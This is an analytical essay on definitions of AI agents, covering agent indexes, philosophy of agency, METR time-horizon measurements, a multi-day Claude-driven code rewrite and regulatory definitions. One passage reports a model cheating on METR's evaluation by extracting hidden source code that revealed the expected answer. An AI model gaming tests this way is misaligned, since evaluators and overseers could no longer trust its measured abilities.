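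All the definitions except Huyen's and Google's more or less require a language model, which excludes the thermostat, the payroll program and the chess engine whatever they do. That makes sense for people who build with language models, but it makes the definitions unsuitable for describing what such systems have in common with older agents. The control test also leaves out consequences, so Anthropic's definition includes a search assistant that changes nothing but excludes a fixed workflow that sends ten thousand emails.

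### Choosing systems for the AI Agent Index

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* covers 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. It does not choose or propose a definition of an agent, but uses Chan and colleagues' four characteristics as loose criteria. In practice, a system had to be able to do a diverse range of tasks and have a "meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o", the version of ChatGPT then in wide use. It also had to be a product in use or competitive open-source software, with a few discretionary exceptions.

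This produced some surprising omissions. The compilers left out ReAct because people could no longer use it competitively, and AutoGPT, one of Weng's examples of an agent, which they classed as a development framework. The comparison with ChatGPT-4o was quick to apply but becomes outdated, because a system that stood out in 2024 might not stand out from ordinary chat products two years later.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, also decline to define an agent, but they replace the comparison with four requirements. A system had to meet all of them by 31 December 2025:

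- Autonomy: at least level 2 on a five-level scale based on the user's role. The user is an operator at L1, a collaborator at L2, a consultant at L3, an approver at L4 and an observer at L5.
- Goal complexity: the system reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own and accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.
- Environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
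- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

The system also had to meet at least one test of importance: it had at least 10,000 searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub; its developer was worth at least $1 billion; or its developer belonged to one of several industry or transparency initiatives. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. Searches with language models produced 95 candidates, and 30 met all the conditions.

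The thresholds make borderline cases easier to settle. The requirement for write access excludes the search assistant, and Staufer and colleagues treat ordinary web search in ChatGPT and Claude as retrieval. The coding system would meet the agency requirements if it could handle varied tasks, but they would exclude it if it could only write software. They included Claude Code because people can use it for work other than coding.

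Three tool calls are a poor measure of planning, however. A system that lists the same folder three times makes three calls. Another might use a single call to submit a short program that carries out thirty operations, as OpenAI's Agents API allows. The count depends partly on how engineers package the tools.

The autonomy requirement is also somewhat inexact. Staufer and colleagues equate L2 on their own scale with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, at which the system needs a person only for critical decisions. But at L2 the user and the system plan and carry out the work together, which seems to involve less autonomy than A.3.

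They found large differences between types of product:

| Type | Systems | Example | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent | Mostly L1 to L3, higher for some functions |
| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet | L4 to L5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | HubSpot Breeze | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 once running |

One product can cover much of the scale, so a level describes how a system is used as much as the system itself. Someone using ChatGPT might ask a question at L1 and a minute later start a research task at L3 or above. With the business systems, a person may configure every trigger and permission, and an incoming email can then start the system with no one watching.

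Staufer and colleagues took these levels from public documents and did not test the systems. They found little information about safety. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 systems showed the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent as opposed to the underlying model.

### The model, the scaffold or the whole

Builders disagree, often without noticing, about which part of a system is the agent. Hykes and Wickham say it is the language model. Weng describes the model as the agent's brain, and LangChain and Anthropic use the term for systems that use models. In OpenAI's developer guide, an agent consists of a model, instructions and tools.

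The model alone is a poor candidate for the agent. It turns one text into another, keeps nothing afterwards, and may be serving thousands of unrelated users at once. The scaffold alone is no better, because without a model it has no tool calls to run. Only the two together, with their tools and permissions, can perceive an error and correct it. Staufer and colleagues similarly say that safety depends on planning, tools, memory and policies as well as on the model. A company that evaluates only the model can miss what happens when someone connects it to a payment system.

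Treating the whole system as the agent can leave it unclear how many agents there are. OpenAI's Agents API lets a main agent hand work to subagents, which may all run on the same model but each keep a separate context. When they share a model, there is one agent if an agent is a model, several if an agent is a model with its own context and task, and one if an agent is everything that serves the user's request. Huyen notes that if each component counts as an agent, most agents are groups of agents. Franklin and Graesser accepted the same result for Sumpy, an agent whose four parts are also agents.

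Even when it is clear what an agent consists of, its parts can belong to different companies, and no single company controls the whole. In HubSpot Breeze, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the software around them, and the business using it supplies the instructions and permissions. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use and that the business can't inspect the model.

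### Are these agents in the philosophers' sense?

Staufer and colleagues say they use words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand, without attributing human-like agency to the systems. Willison goes further, saying that AI agents, unlike people, cannot form their own goals or answer for their decisions. Many philosophers require less than this to call something an agent.

Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), argues that artificial systems that learn from reward can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He also argues that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can act for reasons. Applied to language models, this would make training important as well as tools. A model that developers have rewarded for completing tasks with tools would have a better claim to agency than one trained only to predict text, because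 it has learned from the success or failure of its own actions.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung rejects a single threshold for agency and instead gives each system a profile, grading it on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. The single-message chatbot has almost no direct impact, whatever its other scores, while the coding system has a good deal. On this view, comparing the two profiles is more informative than asking which system is really an agent.

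*Transforming Agency* (Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, 2024) concludes instead that language models as such are not agents, based on the conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. A language model fails the individuality condition because its own activity does not produce it or even directly affect it. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own goals. It partly fails the requirement to be the active source of its interactions because it does not start or sustain them. Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as a "linguistic automaton", a kind of library that talks, which can take part in purposeful activity without having purposes.

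A scaffold weakens some of these objections. The coding system's notes let its activity affect the whole system even if the model stays the same, and a scaffold that starts new sessions by itself keeps the interaction going for days. But the system still doesn't maintain itself, and its goals still come from its training and the person who made the request.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about goals. Butlin's account allows goals that a system acquires through training, while Barandiaran and Almendros require goals that arise from the system's own organisation. An outside origin can't by itself disqualify a goal, since evolution gave animals theirs. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that an animal dies if it doesn't eat, while a failed test does the coding system no harm. This difference is real but seems more relevant to whether anything is at stake for the system than to whether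 it acts. When the system rewrites a file to make a test pass, it selects changes by their results, and it would do so whether or not failure threatened its existence.

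## What it means to act over days

Some definitions ask an agent to persist, to run continuously or to act "over an extended period". Length of operation alone doesn't separate the coding system, which works on a repository for days, from a thermostat, which runs for years. Such phrases can refer to the planning horizon or to at least four other quantities. Persistence can mean continuous operation, as in most of the 1990s definitions that mention it, or kept state, as in Bent's scale of temporal coherence. Running time is how long the system takes over one job, and task length, on which the time horizon is based, is how long a skilled person would take over the same job. The table gives rough values for the five test systems.

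| System | Continuous operation | Kept state | Planning horizon | Running time | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Years | Which way it last switched | None | Its job never ends | No clear equivalent |
| Payroll program | One run | None | None | Minutes | Perhaps several days |
| Chess engine | One game | None between games | Perhaps twenty moves | About an hour | About an hour |
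| Chatbot | One reply | None | Hard to tell | Seconds | Minutes or hours |
| Coding system | Days, with restarts | Code and notes in the repository | Hard to tell | Days | Perhaps weeks |

Running continuously is not evidence that a system plans ahead, and neither is completing a task that would take a person days. The thermostat runs the longest but has no planning horizon, because it makes no forecasts. The payroll program produces payslips that a clerk might need days to prepare by hand, but it stops as soon as it finishes them.

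Whether the running time or the planning horizon matters depends on why someone is asking. An operator who wants to know how much damage could build up before anyone checks needs to know the running time. Bostrom's argument about self-preservation depends on the planning horizon.

### How far ahead a reward counts

In reinforcement learning, a designer can set how much the future counts with a single number, the discount factor g, which lies between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts for gᵏ of its value. The weights of all future steps add up to

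1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

This sum is the effective horizon. If g is 0.99, all future steps together carry as much weight as 100 steps at full value. The weight falls gradually, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

At one step a minute, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 minutes. Three days contain 4,320 minutes, so an effective horizon of three days needs a factor of 1 − 1/4,320, or about 0.99977. This small difference can change which action is best. Suppose a coding system loses one point by writing a test now but will avoid losing ten points in three days. With a factor of 0.99, those ten points are worth about a billionth of a billionth of a point today, so the system should skip the test. With 0.99977, they are worth 3.7 points, so it should write the test.

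The discount factor determines how many steps ahead a system looks, so the time this covers depends on the length of a step. A system that acts once an hour takes 72 steps in three days, so a factor of 0.986 is enough to look that far ahead.

A high discount factor also doesn't show that a system plans. The discount factor determines which consequences training rewards, and a system trained to value the next three days may simply have learned to write tests early. The distant consequences shaped that habit, but the system doesn't have to work them out when it acts. The coding system's planning horizon is hard to determine partly because someone who gives a language model a task in words doesn't specify a discount factor.

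### Long goals and models of the world

A system's behaviour may reflect a good deal of information about the consequences of its actions, even if the system never works them out. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A goal can have several stages in a fixed order, such as fetching a key, opening a door and switching on a light, and the number of stages is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in their example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

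The proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern it never change.
- The agent sees the complete state of the environment and has at least two possible actions.
- It always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. (The proof actually needs this only for a small set of goals.)

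Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can give the policy goals and watch its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent does as well as possible, a depth of 51 keeps the error to 0.1 or less. An agent with only half the best possible success rate needs a depth of 101 for the same guarantee. Repeating this for every action and state gives a world model, a set of estimates of what each action leads to.

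The method offers the agent alternatives. Suppose a robot's grip on a cup holds with some unknown probability. A tester asks the robot either to grip the cup in more than 30 of 50 attempts or to fail in at least 20, and to indicate its choice with its first move. A competent robot chooses the more likely alternative. The tester repeats the question with other numbers and estimates the grip's reliability from the point where the robot's choice changes.

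An agent that looks only one step ahead need not contain such a model. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for every goal the agent must reach on its next step, and prove that nobody can learn anything about the size of P from its choices. Roughly, such an agent only needs to know which action works best. Someone who presses a switch to get light shows that pressing is better than not pressing, which could be true whether the switch works 99% or 2% of the time.

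But depth is the number of stages, and a single stage can last for days. A goal such as "eventually reach the summit" has a depth of one. The formula therefore guarantees nothing about an agent that can meet only goals like this, and the result about looking one step ahead doesn't cover such an agent either. The theorem also doesn't apply to the thermostat, which can't accept a sequence of goals.

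Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the last assumption. But the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

The theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show what the agent uses the model for, including whether it plans. A vast table listing a good action for every history and goal would encode the same information, and a program could look up its actions there without working anything out. The theorem does rule out an agent that can meet many different multi-stage goals while its behaviour carries no information about how its environment works.

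The coding system doesn't exactly satisfy the assumptions, because it sees only part of its repository at a time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to agents that can handle a narrower range of goals.

### Tasks measured in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the non-profit METR, introduced the time horizon and set the success rate at 50%.

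METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a model's 50% time horizon is measured. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then connects a model to a scaffold, runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

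METR says that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the systems complete. It measures human hours by timing people who have never seen the project before, so the hours are those a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, would need. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because they could be divided among many people. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. That requires keeping track of earlier attempts, but not necessarily looking ahead.

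According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's limit was. In May, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

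In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next set of results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

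Horizons also look much shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

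*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. It calculates that, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, systems reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview 4 hours at 80%, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap may arise because METR measures tasks by how long they take generally skilled programmers. The essay cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times as fast, so four of METR's hours might be less than half an hour of an OpenAI researcher's time.

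### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Someone who wants to leave a system alone for days needs to know how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model, in which a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task represents. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

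2^(−t/h)

A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would complete a quarter of tasks that take three eight-hour days and about 1% of tasks that take two working weeks. The formula gives 0.8 when t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon is 0.32h.

METR's measurements give lower ratios. On its older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Both models were less reliable on fairly short tasks than Ord's model predicts from their 50% horizons.

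The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that can't do a certain kind of task will fail a 20-minute example as surely as a long one. A constant rate might still describe repeated work of one kind well. METR also reads both horizons from a single fitted curve, so the ratio partly reflects the shape of curve it chose.

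On either view, a system that works for days will probably make mistakes. Its success depends on whether the model that made them, or something else, notices and repairs them.

### Eleven days on Bun

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a programming language called Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were causing crashes. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and he estimated that a small team would need a year. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did it with Anthropic's models, using about 50 workflows over 11 days in May. Each workflow was a loop that handed out tasks to many copies of Claude. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its models before release.)

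The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner decided to translate everything at once and to keep the existing structure.
2. He talked to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. A workflow then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
3. He tried the procedure on three files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another made corrections.
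4. He started the workflow on all 1,448 files. About two minutes later the copies were disrupting one another's unsaved work, so he had Claude change their instructions.
5. Up to 64 copies then worked in parallel. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts this stage at about two days, and at the end of it nothing worked.
6. Another workflow fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in around 12 hours. Others got individual commands working and then worked through Bun's tests.

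The project ran for 11 days and kept its state in the repository. Sumner estimated that the work would have taken a small team a year. The project's planning horizon is less clear, because no single copy of Claude needed to look that far ahead. A copy that translated a file worked from the original, the guide and its own reasoning, and a copy that reviewed a translation received only the changes. The workflows set the order of the stages, and Sumner had chosen the overall strategy before any of them began.

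The multi-day plan was therefore mostly Sumner's. It resembles the plans in Bratman's account of intention, since Sumner settled the main questions early, left the details open, and didn't have each copy reconsider whether to keep Bun's structure. Claude contributed by writing the guide and editing the workflows. But Sumner noticed that the copies were interfering with one another, and he spent most of the 11 days reading their output and having the loops changed when something went wrong. If an agent is a system that adapts when its actions turn out to have different effects, as Kenton and colleagues propose, the best candidate is Sumner and the workflows together.

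METR would probably not count the whole project as one long task either. Translating 1,448 files is largely many shorter tasks done in parallel. Getting the result to compile and pass its tests is closer to METR's idea of a long task, because fixing one fault can expose another. Bun also had an unusually good way to detect mistakes, a test suite with a million checks that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. One success under these conditions, reported by the person who directed it, is not evidence of a time horizon of a year.

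Giving the models the same repository and a one-line request to rewrite it, with nobody watching the loops, would better test whether they could make the plan themselves. Sumner mentions this approach as a way to do a terrible job.

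## Definitions by governments and standards bodies, from 2019

The legal definition of an agent can decide whether a company has legal duties, but few governments have put the word "agent" into law. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed official and corporate texts from four continents and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. Most laws treat an agent as one kind of "AI system", and definitions of agents appear in standards, guidance and working papers. These definitions differ on whether an agent must contain a language model and whether working "over extended periods" takes one agent or several.

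### From AI systems to AI agents

In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, defined an AI system as a machine that could make predictions, recommendations or "decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives defined by humans. Member countries revised the definition in 2023, and the OECD article *What Is AI?* (not the textbook chapter of the same name) shows each change. An AI system is now one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" for explicit or implicit objectives. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they "can influence physical or virtual environments".

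The OECD's 2019 definition did not mention input, so it had no equivalent of perceiving. The revision added input but weakened the requirement to modify the environment, because an output that "can influence" an environment need not do so. It also allowed for goals that are not stated anywhere in the system. The OECD's example is the driving rule "If the traffic light is red, stop". The rule's purpose is to avoid accidents, but this is apparent only to the designer. The vacuum cleaner's one-line rule has a goal in the same sense.

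The single-message chatbot is an AI system under this definition because its reply is content that can influence a reader. The chess engine is one too, and the OECD discusses IBM's Deep Blue, which found good moves largely by reasoning about how the game might continue. The thermostat is a borderline case, and the OECD accepts that there is no clear line between AI and other machines.

The European Union used nearly the same wording in its AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) say the definition is meant to cover a wide range of systems, but they also narrow it. According to *AI know it when AI see it*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, the definition excludes basic data processing and systems that follow predefined rules, and an AI system has an active impact on its surroundings. This seems to exclude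 the thermostat and the payroll program. The chess engine is harder to place because it follows an algorithm that people wrote but uses search, which the Commission lists among the techniques that can make a system AI.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stayed close to the OECD's 2019 wording in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which does not define an agent separately. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and takes actions to achieve its goals. This is close to Russell and Norvig's definition with a goal added, and the thermostat meets it if 20 degrees counts as a goal.

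### What 18 sources mention

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, February 2026) maps existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI to the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system. PPC Land, a news site for the advertising trade, reports that 16 national delegations contributed and more than 190 experts attended a workshop on the draft.

According to PPC Land, the paper reviewed 18 sources. All of them mentioned objectives and outputs, and the outputs were typically actions. Autonomy was also common. Adaptiveness and influence on the environment appeared often but not always, and inference appeared often but was sometimes only implied. Data and input appeared least often, in four sources.

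The low figure for input is weak evidence that perceiving is unimportant. PPC Land suggests that most writers take input for granted. This seems likely, because a system must receive information about its circumstances to adapt to them. The figure also depends on whether a source that mentions "perceiving" counts as mentioning input. The OECD's own definition of an AI agent puts perceiving first.

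A bigger limitation is that the mapping has no element for planning or duration. A source that requires an agent to plan a week's work and one that requires it only to choose the next move could both count under inference, so the counts can't show how many sources require planning. The counts also depend on which sources the OECD picked. Ten definitions from the 1990s, such as those Franklin and Graesser collected, would have given autonomy and communication more prominence than tools.

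The paper also separates autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting a strategy. A thermostat can have autonomy without agency. The OECD requires only "a degree of autonomy" of an AI agent and allows its goals to come from someone else, so a system can meet the OECD's definition of an AI agent without having agency as the OECD defines it.

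The paper gives four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the system only recommends and a person decides whether to act. At the second, the system acts if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it. At the highest, it acts with no human involvement. The coding system is at the highest level while it works, because nobody approves its individual steps.

### AI agents and agentic AI

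The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives two main definitions. AI agents "perceive and act on their environment" with some autonomy, pursue specific goals, use tools where necessary and adapt when their inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents". They can divide up tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives "autonomously over extended periods", in less predictable environments and with minimal supervision.

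Several European institutions make a similar distinction. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes agentic AI as coordinating several agents. Inria (2026), from the Chilean branch of France's computer science institute, lists "orchestrated multi-agent collaboration" among the main characteristics of agentic AI. The European Commission's 2025 report on the European agentic AI landscape calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system", but the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes only that people "sometimes" use the term this way.

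Sapkota and colleagues drew a comparable distinction in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of the research. They associate agentic AI with agents that collaborate, divide up tasks and have lasting memory. They also distinguish it partly by technique. According to Darous's *Agentic AI* (2026), they describe it as a recent approach built on deep learning, reinforcement learning and foundation models (large models, such as language models, adaptable to many tasks). The OECD's definition mentions no technique. Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system, with its dozens of agents, comes close to the OECD's definition of agentic AI but fits Sapkota and colleagues' account poorly because it contained no foundation model.

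Darous, an engineer at CNIL, the French data protection authority, compared French and European definitions in August 2026. He concludes that institutions generally understand agentic AI as several agents directed by foundation models. He also points out that "multi-agent system" is an older term for much the same arrangement. This weakens the case for giving "agentic AI" that meaning, because doing so duplicates an existing term and leaves no term for one agent working independently for days.

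### The wordings side by side

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says an agent in the general computing sense carries out tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and automation", as a program that reorders stock does. It defines agentic AI as the result of connecting a language model or another foundation model to tools such as databases, memory and an operating system. Darous quotes the first definition with "autonomy" in place of "automation". The difference matters because the payroll program automates a clerk's calculations but has very little autonomy if the clerk has to start it.

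The shortest definition comes from Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes an AI agent as an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". Taken alone, this covers the single-message chatbot. But the guidance also discusses characteristics such as perception, action, planning and memory, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. ECIJA's *AI agents and the processing of personal data* (2026) adds that agents act appropriately for their circumstances and objectives, which closely matches the description of acting intelligently in Poole and Mackworth's textbook.

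Singapore released a framework specifically for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. It defines agentic AI systems as systems that use AI agents and "can plan across multiple steps" towards specified objectives (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). According to the framework, there is no consensus on what an agent is, so it lists common features instead.

| Text and term | Perceiving | Modifying | Planning | Duration | Language model |
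|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI system | "the input it receives" | Outputs that "can influence" environments | Only "infers" | Not mentioned | Not required |
| NIST, AI system | Not mentioned | Outputs "influencing real or virtual environments" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 22989, AI agent | Senses its environment | Takes actions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required |
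| OECD, AI agents | "perceive" | "act on their environment" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required |
| OECD, agentic AI | Through its agents | Through its agents | "break down tasks" | "extended periods" | Not required |
| European Commission, AI agent | "receive and process input" | Actions that "may interact with or affect" the environment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Typical (a general-purpose model) |
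| ICO, agentic AI | "a wide range of potential inputs" | Uses tools, runs code | "generating plans" | Memory, but no minimum time | Required, or another foundation model |
| AEPD, AI agent | Among its characteristics | Among its characteristics | Among its characteristics | Memory, among its characteristics | Required |
| EDPS, agentic AI | Can search the web and databases | Uses external tools | Reasons and plans | Persistent memory | Not required |
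| Singapore, agents | Not mentioned | "action taking", such as creating files | "independent planning" | "over multiple steps" | Not required |

The texts that define agents or agentic AI all mention action, but they don't all require a change to the environment. The European Commission's wording, "may interact with or affect", includes a search assistant that reads web pages without altering anything. Inria, as Darous quotes it, requires autonomy in action, not just in access to information, which would exclude that assistant.

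The texts in the table are least exact about duration. None sets a minimum time, and Singapore's "multiple steps" might take a second or a month. A system with memory doesn't necessarily act over extended periods, because it can store a user's preferences for years and use them only in jobs that take a minute.

New Zealand's guidance from July 2025 describes agentic AI as performing tasks for "a user or another system", much as IBM's white paper did in the 1990s. According to Darous, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology uses one definition for both agents and agentic AI: a program that makes decisions or carries out actions using AI models. The council grades autonomy on five levels, the lowest of which is following predefined rules.

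### Does an agent need a language model?

A robot vacuum cleaner that steers round furniture senses its surroundings, changes them and pursues a goal. Darous gives such cleaners as an example of early AI agents. They are agents under the ISO/IEC 22989 and OECD definitions, but they are agents under the AEPD's definition only if they contain a language model. The ICO counts them as agents in its general sense of the word, but not as "agentic AI".

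This exclusion does little harm in data protection guidance. A robot cleaner that maps someone's home and sends the map to its manufacturer raises questions about personal data, but data protection law still applies to the map even though the guidance doesn't cover the robot. A narrow scope also lets regulators concentrate on problems with language models. The ICO mentions invented facts and unexpected plans, which are not much of a risk with a cleaner that follows a fixed route.

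The same wording would work poorly in a rule about physical safety. Suppose a manufacturer sells two robot cleaners with identical wheels and brushes, and one uses a language model to understand spoken requests. Either can trip someone on the stairs, but a rule limited to systems with language models would cover only one.

The EU's AI Act avoids that problem because it doesn't require a language model. But a cleaner that only follows predefined rules may not be an AI system under the Act, even though it would be an agent under the international standard. The European Commission says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents". That seems right for the agents it describes as typical, which contain a general-purpose model, but not for everything that engineers have called an agent.

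### Can one agent be agentic AI?

Suppose the coding system runs a single copy of a language model, which divides a large request into features and works on them for four days without supervision. It pursues a complex objective over an extended period, but under the OECD's definition it is an AI agent but not agentic AI, because it doesn't consist of several coordinated agents. If its engineers add a second copy of the model to check the tests, the system becomes agentic AI, although its permissions and the work it does haven't changed.

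Kim and colleagues' medical question-answering system uses coordinated agents that divide up a task, but it finishes quickly and changes nothing outside itself. The number of agents, the duration of the work and the amount of supervision can vary separately, so many systems meet only part of a definition that combines them.

The OECD's loose wording softens this. The OECD describes what agentic AI "generally" refers to, and its definition of an AI agent doesn't exclude one that runs for days. The working paper also imposes no duties, so no one currently gains a legal advantage by using only a single agent. Osmond and Jego warn that such definitions could give single agents a safe harbour, which would become a real concern if a law adopted the distinction.

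Groups of agents are worth studying separately because when one agent passes a mistaken instruction to another, it may be hard to establish whose mistake it was, especially if the agents belong to different companies. The ICO thinks customers' agents may one day deal directly with sellers' agents. But a single agent with access to a bank account can also spend the money badly, so a rule about unsupervised action should cover single agents as well as groups.

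The next table applies four of these definitions, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system, to the five test systems and the vacuum cleaner.

| System | ISO/IEC 22989 agent | AEPD agent | ICO agentic AI | OECD agentic AI | AI system under the EU Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, if its setting is a goal | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Robot vacuum without a language model | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on how it navigates |
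| Payroll program | Only if reading a file is sensing | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Chess engine | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Chatbot | Only if replying is an action | Yes, on the short definition | No, because it has no tools | No | Yes |
| Coding system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with several agents | Yes |

### Capability and architecture

Osmond and Jego mainly criticize official definitions for confusing what a model can do with how engineers have built the system around it. Their clearest target is the G7 group of large economies, whose guiding principles concentrate on "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". They argue that a very capable model has no agency if it only writes text, while an older, smaller one can have a great deal if it runs in a loop and has permission to change a database. Regulators who look only at the model therefore miss the instructions,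 permissions and surrounding code that determine what the system can change.

This is a good argument, and the single-message chatbot and the coding system illustrate it, since both could use the same model. It works less well against the EU's AI Act because, as the European Commission explains, the Act treats models as components that become AI systems only when someone adds further parts such as a user interface. But the Act is vulnerable where it allows "the level of autonomy or tool use of the model" to be decisive when the Commission assesses whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A model's tools and freedom to act depend largely on the scaffold, so the same model can have many tools in one product and none in another.

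Osmond and Jego also object to levels of autonomy because they see the change from a single reply to a loop with tools as a difference in kind, not degree. They are right that a program either contains such a loop or doesn't, but the developer of one that does can still require approval for every tool call, for payments only, or for nothing. These settings are among the design decisions they want regulators to examine, and the OECD's four levels describe them fairly well.

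Osmond and Jego's complaint about learning has a similar weakness. The government of New South Wales defines an AI agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning". Osmond and Jego reply that the model itself normally stays the same, so a rule that called for fresh checks after "learning" would trigger them when nothing had changed. This is true of the model, but a coding system that reads yesterday's notes may act differently today, so the system has changed. Their complaint overlooks the distinction between model and system, which they accuse regulators of missing.

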